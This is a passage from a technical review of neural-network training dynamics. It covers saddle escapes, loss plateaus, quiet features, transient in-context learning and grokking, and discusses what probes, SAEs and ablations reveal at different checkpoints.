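The linear parts of different features can also cancel. Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features so that their linear parts increasingly opposed each other. Each feature kept its strength, but Γ fell and the plateau lengthened by the predicted factor. If the linear parts cancel completely, the law no longer applies. A long plateau therefore doesn't imply that the individual features are weak.

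These results are compatible with linear networks learning modes one by one, because a network with a single output has only one mode to learn. Rawal and DeWeese also follow training only up to the first escape. After that, the network still has to learn the nonlinear parts of the features, and it may do so in stages.

### The first escape in ReLU networks

A ReLU function has its bend exactly at zero, so a ReLU network doesn't become linear when its weights are small. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, instead used the fact that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. This let them study the direction of the whole set of weights separately from its size. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size. They settle into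 what the paper calls an escape direction and then grow along it.

Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction the later layers are close to rank one. They measure this by the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest. In layer ℓ that share is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c),

where the constant c depends on the data and the escape speed. The result says little about networks of ordinary depth. With c = 1, the bound only drops below 100 percent after layer 81.

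The experiments are more informative for ordinary networks. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits and saw two plateaus. After the first plateau, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. By the end of training, a second dominant singular value had emerged. A researcher who looked only at the later layers after the first plateau would have found a single dominant direction and could easily have underestimated how much those layers would eventually represent.

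The fastest escape direction can have a rank above one in early layers. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle that alternately pull the output up and down. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, but a direction with rank two in the first layer has speed 0.5. When they searched for escape directions with gradient descent, only some runs found one faster than 0.414, though wider networks succeeded more often. In a narrow network, the random start can therefore affect how many dominant directions the first layer has, as well as which neurons carry them.

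Less is known about later saddles. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied those at which some neurons are switched off. They proved that a network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it long enough for the small weights to settle in direction while remaining small. This resembles the silent alignment of linear networks, but it happens on a later plateau. A checkpoint from that plateau could therefore contain the directions of the next neurons to become active, but so weakly that ablation would hardly detect them.

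In their experiments, some of these neurons then became active while others stayed off until the next saddle. Kumar and Haupt used this pattern to design a training method that starts with one neuron per layer and adds more during training. The method shows that a network can learn by adding neurons in stages, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training does the same.

### Where the account breaks down

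Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The starting weights must lie near a set of weights for which the network behaves as if it had too few units for the task. The network must also leave each saddle along a path that adds only a few units at a time.

Networks with tanh neurons can fail the second condition. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so small starting weights become rank one, as in a linear network. But doubling the input to tanh doesn't double its output, so two neurons with proportional weights don't act as one unit, and nothing keeps their weights proportional as they grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. The escape-time law still applies to tanh networks, so they can have a long first plateau without later ones. Low rank at an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence of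 how the rest of training will go.

Networks with large random starting weights usually don't meet the first condition. Their loss tends to fall smoothly, and in the extreme case, called lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values. Probes or SAEs fitted at different checkpoints of such a network should find mostly the same hidden directions, since most of them come from the random starting weights. Those directions would differ between seeds even if the trained networks computed nearly the same function.

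A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that training was lazy. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights of low rank. When the rank was lower than the task required, the loss fell immediately and only later reached plateaus. When the rank matched what the task required, the loss fell quickly with no plateau, but the network still learned a low-rank solution, the kind theorists associate with feature learning.

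These exceptions matter for large networks, which combine many kinds of layer and learn many patterns at once, so saddles may explain only part of how they train. Bantzis and colleagues point out that small starting weights are one of several routes out of lazy training. Others include large learning rates, noisy updates and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. An intermediate regime between lazy training and the saddle-to-saddle regime has more complicated dynamics. Closely spaced patterns can also hide the plateaus, as they do in linear networks.

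The theory has further gaps for deeper networks. The analysis of the two causes covers only two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same distinction holds within each layer of a deeper one. A transformer has attention layers, ordinary layers, and skip connections that carry activations past them. The theory doesn't predict which layers would gain units at a given transition, and a network with skip connections might instead start using whole layers. Kumar and Haupt describe proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

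It is also unknown whether Zhang and colleagues have found every kind of saddle. If they have, a researcher could infer from a plateau that a narrower network could compute the same function at that checkpoint. For now, researchers who see a plateau in a transformer's loss have to test this directly, for example by checking whether some heads duplicate one another or can be removed without changing the output.

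## Small transformers: features that form while the loss is flat, and circuits that later vanish

Plateaus are easiest to study in small transformers trained on tasks with known solutions, because researchers can look for the steps of a known solution at each checkpoint and judge whether a tool's finding is right. In some of these experiments, useful features formed before the loss fell, and in others a working circuit was gone by the end of training.

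### Carry bits before correct sums

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 18,544 transformers on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, five problems about graphs, and three about sequences of bits or numbers. No network saw the same example twice, so none could succeed by memorizing. On six of the tasks, the loss fell slowly or not at all over a wide range of training budgets, then dropped sharply. Single training runs followed the same pattern.

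Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would compute. When adding numbers, one such value is the carry from the previous column. In breadth-first search, which visits a graph's points in order of distance from a starting point, one is the queue of points still to visit. As a baseline, they fitted the same probes to networks with random weights.

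Probes for the carry in addition and the queue in breadth-first search beat the baseline while the task loss was still flat or falling slowly. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. In the addition task, the carry became readable at early output positions first, whereas in breadth-first search the later positions came first. Some other features became readable only during or after the drop in loss. Researchers had already seen hidden progress in the weights of networks learning modular addition, but these probes recovered specific steps of an algorithm.

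Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. In binary addition, for example, an output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits in that column and the carry. When the inputs are random, someone who knows only the carry, or the carry and one of the input bits, still has a 50 percent chance of guessing the output bit. A network could therefore compute every carry correctly and barely reduce its loss, because the only output bit it could then predict is the last one, which is the final carry.

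Naidu and colleagues tested whether the features mattered by moving the activations to the nearest point on the boundary between the probe's two answers. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, compared with removing a random direction. The "first operand" is the next bit of the first number, which the network needs for its next output.

| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
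|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | first operand | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | first operand | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | first operand | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search | queue | −43.6 |

The carry mattered every time, but the results for the first operand were inconsistent. Any network that adds must use the first operand's bit, so the 16-bit network presumably had another way to get it.

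Naidu and colleagues ablated networks that could already add. An earlier version of their paper also gives the loss before ablation, which for addition was below one billionth. The ablations therefore show that a network needs the carry once it has learned to add, but not whether a network on the plateau was using it.

After the plateau ended and the loss dropped, the probes for many quiet features became less accurate again, though they still beat the baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that networks trained with the most compute may represent these values differently.

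### A plateau caused by slow attention

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. Its input was a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output had to copy the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring numbers, minus 17 if the sum was 17 or more.

On the plateau, the network got the first output right and most of the others wrong. It also repeated itself, and within about 50 training steps roughly 80 percent of its outputs matched the next one. The hidden activations at different output positions, apart from the first, became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Both patterns were absent before training.

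Meanwhile the network was learning where to attend. Each output depends on only one or two of the input numbers, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to those inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

They then changed the attention during training to test whether it was slowing learning. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the network learned sooner and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau and the repetition. They also gave new networks some of the final weights from a finished run and trained the rest. The plateau disappeared when they supplied the final embeddings and attention weights, but remained when they supplied only the final feedforward layer, or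 only the final embeddings and output layer.

Language models go through a similar but brief phase. In four Pythia models, the similarity rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. Other plateaus may not involve parallel activations. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes a synthetic task on which the loss in ordinary training stayed near that of a constant output for a long time, although the activations did not fully collapse in this way.

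These measurements suggest what each tool would show midway through Gopalani and Hu's plateau. A probe can subtract the part that the activations share and magnify the differences, so the right numbers should become easier to read with a probe as attention shifts towards them.

An SAE would probably miss much of this. At a similarity of 0.95, a single direction accounts for about 95 percent of the squared length of the activations within a sequence. An SAE could reconstruct them well with very few features, and the penalty on active features would make it less likely to represent the small remaining differences. An SAE trained on the finished network might not help either. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied SAEs to the weights that turn final activations into token scores in Pythia-160M, and found that one fitted to the last checkpoint failed on early ones.

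Ablating the attention head would spoil the first output but do little harm to the others, because they are mostly wrong already. A researcher would correctly conclude that the head copies the first number, but would miss that it was also starting to find the numbers to add.

### Ablating at every checkpoint

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, repeated their ablations throughout training. They used a puzzle in which eight stones sit at the corners of a cube and each potion turns a stone into one of its neighbors along an edge. The transformer saw examples of most potions and had to infer the effect of one that the examples left out. Leaving out that potion and its opposite splits the cube into two halves, and the answer always lies in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone.

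By about epoch 100, the network had learned to choose among the eight stones in the puzzle instead of all 108 possible ones. It then learned to pick a neighbour of the starting stone, using the stones' reward values to identify neighbours. Two of the three neighbours lie in the wrong half, so for a while it chose the correct half less often than chance. It solved the whole task by about epoch 320.

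Saha and colleagues then erased the starting stone's reward value at each checkpoint. The dip disappeared, and the network became better at choosing the correct half than at choosing the exact stone within it. It evidently had some ability to find the correct half that didn't show in its usual behaviour. Testing only the intact network during the dip would have shown a bias towards the wrong half and missed the alternative strategy.

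The order of such stages may be fairly stable across runs, as the theory predicts when the data favour one order. Saha and colleagues saw the same stages with three seeds. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that small transformers learning algebra with changing symbols went through the same sequence of loss drops and plateaus across seeds and settings.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

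Probes on a plateau might read information the network isn't using, and this is a plausible concern for the carry. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the lower-order parts of the two numbers add up to at least a certain power of two, so a linear probe that can read the input bits can compute the carry from them. Its success might therefore mean only that the network has gathered the bits in one place, without having computed the carry. The random-weight baseline doesn't rule this out, because training could improve how the bits are gathered before the network computes the carry.

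Sometimes a probe succeeds before any training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a formula that picks out one digit of a number in a given base. Linear probes could read the formula's intermediate values, in some cases to a substantial degree even from the untrained network.

Even so, a network can make real progress on a plateau, as with silent alignment in linear networks. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) proves a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks whose target depends on only a few directions in the input. For one family of targets and sufficiently small starting weights, the network finds all of those directions while its loss is still near 1, before the loss falls. A new output layer fitted to the hidden units at that point has an error more than 0.399 lower than one fitted the same way before training.

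The theorem requires extreme settings, but Kumar saw the same effect in ordinary simulations. For one target, the refitted layer's error fell from 0.829 to 0.455 in 200 updates, averaged over 50 random starts, while the network's loss stayed near 1. Kumar applied the same limit to the size of the refitted layer's weights at every checkpoint. Without such a limit, a probe might score almost as well before training as it does later, which happens in wide linear networks.

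*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) describes an experiment that produced this state in deeper networks by freezing the later layers partway through training. The loss had been falling but went flat, while the first layer's features continued to improve. Unfreezing the later layers made the loss fall again. In these networks, the plateau lasted as long as the later layers failed to adapt to what the first layer had learned.

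So the objection holds for the plateau itself, but a probe used there can still detect real progress and may give early warning of a drop in loss. The warning is unreliable because the network may never use what the probe can read. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read carries in language models, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that a true-or-false probe relied on most with those that most affected the model's own answer. The two sets overlapped only weakly, and ablating features that mattered only to the probe left the model's behaviour unchanged.

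An ablation on the plateau can't easily settle the matter, since the network has little performance to lose. Gopalani and Hu's approach is more promising because it measures the effect on later learning. The equivalent test for the carry would be to keep removing its direction during training and see whether the loss drops later than it otherwise would.

### In-context learning that fades

A finding can also be right about what a network uses at one point in training and stop being true later. The best-studied case is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Researchers noticed this ability in GPT-3 in 2020, although OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for it. Later work mostly assumed that the ability would last once it emerged.

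In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by training for much longer. They showed a 12-layer transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image to label. Some of the eight always came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead. To measure in-context learning, they randomly relabeled the classes in each test sequence, which made the memorized labels useless.

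Earlier experiments with this setup stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million steps. In both of their seeds, in-context learning rose, peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) later found a similar decline in another classification task.

Using more classes or a wider network slowed the decline of in-context learning, but making the network deeper didn't reliably help. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks, although it returned when the penalty was too strong. They didn't test large language models, which also lose features during training, but they suggested that the many rare words in natural text might delay any loss of in-context learning in those models.

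### Two strategies that share a layer

To find the cause, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two attention layers (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third for the network to label, drawn from 12,800 classes. One test swapped the two labels. A network that learned from context would give the swapped label, while one that relied on memory would give the original.

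Early on, the network followed the context almost every time, but by the end it gave the remembered label almost every time. It still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context, though it didn't matter which image the label was next to. When the label was missing, the network produced it only 0.08 percent of the time. The paper calls this hybrid strategy, in which the network uses its memory to choose among the labels in the context, context-constrained in-weights learning.

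The two strategies use almost the same second layer. In in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each image onto the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose copied information matches the new image, and copy that label to the output. These two steps are called an induction circuit. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The second layer then selects the label that the model has memorized for the new image's class and copies it to the output.

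Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved almost as it had originally, except during the initial plateau. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer.

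This sharing helps in-context learning emerge. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every training sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the final second layer from the original run. That layer might have been suitable only because the original run had once used in-context learning, so they also tried second layers from a run whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones didn't.

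The strategies also compete, because they require the first layer to do different things. Singh and colleagues continued training checkpoints from the hybrid-only run on the original data. In-context learning appeared briefly when they started from an early checkpoint, but never when the hybrid strategy had already fully formed. The hybrid strategy depends little on in-context learning. When they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed almost as usual.

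They summarized the interaction in a small model with the loss

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α|a|²|d|².

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on the vectors a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which depends on d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalizes a and d both being large, which represents competition in the first layer. In the simulations, d had 160 entries and a had only 20, so in-context learning developed faster.

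If in-context learning becomes perfect, E₁ is zero but a loss of μE₂ remains, so training continues to improve the hybrid strategy. Once E₂ reaches zero, the variable a no longer reduces the loss, and the competition term drives it to zero. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove the error completely, and the one learned faster remains.

The model suggested that in-context learning would persist if it worked as well as the hybrid strategy. In-context learning was at a disadvantage partly because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the image the network had to label. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in the larger network from the 2023 experiments.

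Shared circuits may not explain every case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same rise and fall in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) found it in kernel regression, a method with fixed features that can't form circuits. Each input contained several examples of one linear rule, drawn from a limited set of training rules. With more data, the method first learned the average rule, then learned to infer new rules, and finally memorized the training rules. Turnbull and Simon showed that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorized one, so a learner that picks up simple patterns first will reach the general solution before it memorizes.

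They also trained transformers on this task. When they changed the set of rules to remove its more complicated statistics but kept the number of rules the same, the transformers memorized substantially later, as their theory predicts. Transience therefore doesn't always require competition between circuits. The weight-swapping experiments are still good evidence of what happened in the two-layer network, which was learning a different task.

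### What an audit at the peak would have predicted

Suppose a researcher had audited the two-layer network when in-context learning was at its peak. Behavioural tests would have shown that the network followed its context. Ablation would have supported this, because Singh and colleagues found that removing three first-layer heads (1, 4 and 7) from checkpoints around the peak reduced in-context learning to chance. The researcher could justifiably have reported an induction circuit and named its parts.

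By the end of training, the network almost never followed swapped labels, although its earlier behavior would have made it natural to predict that it would continue to. Performance on the training data would not have revealed this change, since both strategies give the right answer there.

The finding that second-layer heads copy labels from the context would still have been true of the finished network, but the heads would have been copying as part of the hybrid strategy. Someone who returned to the network and checked only those heads could be misled.

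The model needed the three first-layer heads at those checkpoints, but in-context learning still emerged, only slightly later, when Singh and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights with all three switched off. Different starting weights shifted the timing of the rise and fall without changing the overall pattern, so two runs could be using different strategies at the same step.

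In a version of the network with feedforward layers and only five images per class, in-context learning faded and then came back. Researchers who found it gone in a later audit therefore couldn't safely predict that it would stay gone.

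## Grokking: what tools find before, during and after delayed generalization

Most of the plateaus in small transformers come before the network has fitted its training data, but in grokking the delay comes afterwards. The network soon gets every training example right but does badly on unseen examples, and it learns to handle those only much later, often suddenly. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. Researchers have since worked out in detail what some of these networks compute, so they can check what a tool would find at each stage.

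### Addition on a circle

The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and a sum that reaches 7 starts again from 0, so 5 + 4 = 2. Researchers train the network on some of the possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

This task has a geometric solution. If the seven numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, 5 sits at about 257 degrees and 4 at about 206. Their angles add up to 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. A network can choose an answer by giving each candidate c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 still score 0.62, so a little noise could cause a mistake.

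A second circle separates the right answer more clearly from the others. If the numbers make twice as many turns around it, the right answer, 2, again scores 1, but 1 and 3 now score −0.22. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 0.40 for any other. A circle's frequency is the number of full turns the numbers make around it. The method is called the Fourier algorithm because it breaks the problem into waves of different frequencies.

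The hard part is combining the two inputs. A network that stores the sine and cosine of each angle separately can use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and a similar one for the sine, but it then has to multiply.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a one-layer transformer had learned this algorithm for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's variance. Removing the ten directions that carry the five frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) made the network do worse than random guessing. Removing all the other frequencies from the output reduced the loss by 70 percent.

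### Three phases of training

After identifying the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured two quantities at earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output. For the excluded loss, they removed only those five and tested the network on its training examples. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely raise the loss of a network that has only memorized, but should sharply raise the loss of one that adds on circles.

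Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped.

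The circuit therefore formed before test performance jumped, and the jump came when the network lost what it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which favors the solution that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, their networks did not grok.

The table shows what an auditor with the right tools could correctly conclude at three checkpoints.

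| Checkpoint | Behavior | Effect of removing the five frequencies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | Good on training pairs, poor on new ones | Little | The network looks up memorized answers |
| Epoch 8,000 | Perfect on training pairs, poor on new ones | Training loss rises | The network partly looks up answers and partly adds on circles |
| Epoch 15,000 | Good on all pairs | Performance collapses | The network adds on circles |

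Behavioral tests alone would not distinguish the first two checkpoints. An auditor relying on them at epoch 8,000 would correctly predict that the network fails on new pairs, but would miss a largely complete circuit that would soon dominate its outputs. Keeping only the five frequencies would have revealed the circuit, because this improved performance on new pairs before the intact network improved.

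Ablation is also more informative on the plateau before grokking than on a plateau before fitting, when the network has little performance to lose. A network about to grok already gets its training examples right, so an auditor can measure how much of that performance depends on the new circuit.

These measurements rely on hindsight. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. At epoch 8,000, nobody would have known which five frequencies to remove. Nanda and colleagues suggest removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the largest rise in loss, and this method gave similar curves. An auditor would still have to know to look for waves. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

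What an auditor finds also depends on which part of the network they examine. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies of modular addition typically find the last layer visibly organized before the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs) have settled. An auditor who looked for circles only in the embeddings might date the circuit too late.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other seeds. All four networks used the same algorithm and went through the same three phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The frequencies also differed. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. An auditor who tested either of these networks with the five frequencies from the original run would have missed the circuit every time.

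No frequency suits the task better than another, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero amount, modulo 113, keeps all the sums correct but turns each frequency into a different one. The random initialization and the random choice of training pairs must therefore determine which frequencies a network uses, much as the random initialization determines the rotation of the hidden units in a linear network.

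### Features that improve while the training loss is flat

In these experiments the training loss was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network could also improve while its training loss stayed flat at a level clearly above zero. This is possible because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, measures confidence as well as correctness. A network that adds modulo 31 can get every training pair right with a loss anywhere from just above zero to just below 3.43, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

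They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units in 20 runs, each with new starting weights and a new random choice of 768 training pairs. Before starting these runs, they tuned the settings on other runs and chose updates 4,500 to 12,000 as the period to examine. During that period, training accuracy was 100 percent in every run, and training loss stayed around 1.5, varying by less than 8 percent. Accuracy on the 193 held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent.

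A probe generalized well before the network did. At regular intervals, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. They never put this layer into the network. It reached 90 percent accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the network reached 90 percent between updates 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,000 updates later. The share of variation in the hidden activations that depended only on a + b rose from about 2 percent to 12 percent over the whole stretch.

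As with the quiet features in other arithmetic tasks, a researcher watching only the training loss would have seen no change. But here the probe had to predict the sums of pairs that neither it nor the network had trained on, so it could not have succeeded by reading out memorized answers.

The unusual optimizer probably matters a great deal. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used steps of fixed length instead of steps that shrink with the gradient, so the weights could keep moving however flat the loss became. In the hidden layer, each step moved the weights equally far along every singular direction of the gradient. In deeper networks, they also tried replacing the hidden-layer step with an ordinary gradient rescaled to a fixed length. Generalization was still delayed in those networks, but the training loss kept falling while they generalized instead of staying flat.

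The paper also proves two theorems showing that a flat loss can coexist with improving features and delayed generalization. Both start from specially constructed weights, and neither shows that a randomly initialized network would reach such a state. Both also require very large networks. The first theorem covers moduli of 101 and above, and requires at least 515,302 hidden units for modulus 101.

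The early warning was less reliable in transformers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted the same kind of output layer to a one-block transformer that added modulo 113. In every run, the fitted layer reached 50 percent accuracy later than the network itself, typically by 1,200 updates. The fit gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies, although the activations carried only 7 to 13 of them. When they restricted the fitted layer to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it led the network by about 700 updates, so whether a probe detects progress before behavior changes can depend on how it is built. Restricting the transformer's own output to those eight frequencies gave about the same lead, so much of the benefit came from filtering out memorized answers.

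*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* explains how fixed-length steps can produce plateaus. Near the bottom of a narrow valley, the steps overshoot, so the network jumps back and forth between the sides. The average loss then stays at a level set by the step length, while slower movement along the valley can still improve the features. In each of 33 settings, this jumping lasted for thousands of steps, during which the network's features either matched the relevant input directions or were still turning towards them. In the six clearest settings, the training loss was 5 to 11 times the loss that refitting the output layer could have achieved.

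Those experiments used regression tasks in which the network had not yet fitted its training data, so they are not examples of grokking. The results also depended on the exact optimizer. On simplified linear versions of the problem, plain gradient descent reached zero loss. In deep networks, adding momentum could disrupt the effect, and so could the approximate step that Muon, the optimizer on which these updates are based, uses in practice. A plateau in an ordinary training run may therefore have a different cause.

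### Whether a network that groks ends up different

If grokking led to different mechanisms from ordinary training, a finding about a trained network would depend on whether it had grokked. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested this by multiplying the random starting weights by a constant while keeping the architecture, data and weight decay the same. Large starting weights made the networks grok, and small ones made them learn steadily.

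The experiments used two tasks. One was addition modulo 113. In the other, a network classified whether a 16 by 16 grid of cells, each pointing up or down, came from an ordered or a disordered state of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. The useful feature in this second task is the energy, which depends on how many neighboring cells point in opposite directions.

Grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same kinds of features. In the magnet task, the activations of final-layer neurons followed the energy closely whether or not the network had grokked. In modular addition, most neurons specialized in a single frequency. A measure of this specialization, which is 0.5 for an equal mix of one sine and one cosine, averaged 0.43 in grokked networks and 0.53 in steadily trained ones.

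The networks differed more in how compactly they stored these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Some steadily trained networks for modular addition could lose far more weights than grokked ones before accuracy suffered. In an extreme case, removing 95 percent of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5 percent. This advantage disappeared with larger training batches and never appeared in the magnet task. A tool that identifies features would therefore probably give similar results for both kinds of network, but an ablation study could find many more dispensable weights in one than in the other.

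Progress before the jump isn't universal either. In modular addition, the neurons became more specialized throughout the plateau, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues' work. In the magnet task, the neurons' match with the energy stayed roughly constant until the network began to generalize, so tracking it would have given no early warning, even though energy was the right feature to track. During that plateau, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would if weight decay were causing nearly all the movement.

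In both tasks, the match with the main feature also kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. In grokked networks for modular addition, compressibility peaked just after the plateau, at 67 percent above its final level. An estimate of how many weights the network needed would therefore differ between that peak and the end of training.

### Whether grokking is an escape from a saddle

Grokking resembles an escape from a saddle because a long wait ends in rapid improvement. Researchers have proposed several explanations for grokking, and whether it is a saddle escape depends on what causes it.

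Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one during training. The generalizing circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing takes larger weights as the training set grows, so above a critical size weight decay favors the generalizing circuit. Barez and colleagues note that this theory correctly predicted two new effects. In semi-grokking, a network trained near the critical size generalizes only partly. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too small a dataset, which is another way a correct finding about a circuit can become outdated.

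This explanation works without a saddle. The network has already reached a valley where the training loss is close to zero, and weight decay pushes it slowly along the valley floor. That would fit what Nanda and colleagues saw during circuit formation, when the total size of the weights fell steadily.

A second explanation is that the network first fits the training data by lazy training, and only later adapts its features to the task. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a theory in which this switch takes a time of order (1/λ) ln α, where λ is the weight decay strength and α is the scale of the starting weights. Under this theory, halving the weight decay would double the delay.

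The role of α is the best evidence against treating grokking as an escape from the saddle at the origin. A network stays near that saddle longer when its starting weights are smaller, but in this theory larger starting weights lengthen the delay before generalization. Manning-Coe and colleagues also produced grokking by making the starting weights larger. A network might still pass near other saddles once its features begin to change, but a lazy start doesn't require it to.

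Rubin and colleagues (2024) describe grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of supercooled water. In such a transition, a system stays in one locally stable state until a fluctuation carries it over a barrier into a better one. A network that behaved like this would be metastable, but it would stay in a local minimum until the transition and pass a saddle only briefly, at the top of the barrier. It would also need randomness to cross the barrier, and there was little in the training runs of Nanda and colleagues, who computed each step from the whole training set.

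None of these explanations describes grokking as a saddle escape of the kind theorists have analyzed in linear networks. Grokking is still good evidence that a network can change a great deal inside while its behavior stays the same, but it can't show how long a network remains at a saddle or in what order it learns modes when it leaves.

### Clocks and pizzas

The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained all learned the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that changing the architecture could produce a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. They called the algorithm that adds angles the "clock" and concluded that the networks with constant attention used a different one, the "pizza".

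A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies on the same line through the center as the midpoint of 6 and 3, because both pairs sum to 2. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplication by using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

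This method is weaker when the midpoint falls close to the center, where all the lines meet. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the center, but that of 6 and 3 is only 0.22. A pizza network's confidence in a sum should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers, whereas a clock network's should be the same for all sums.

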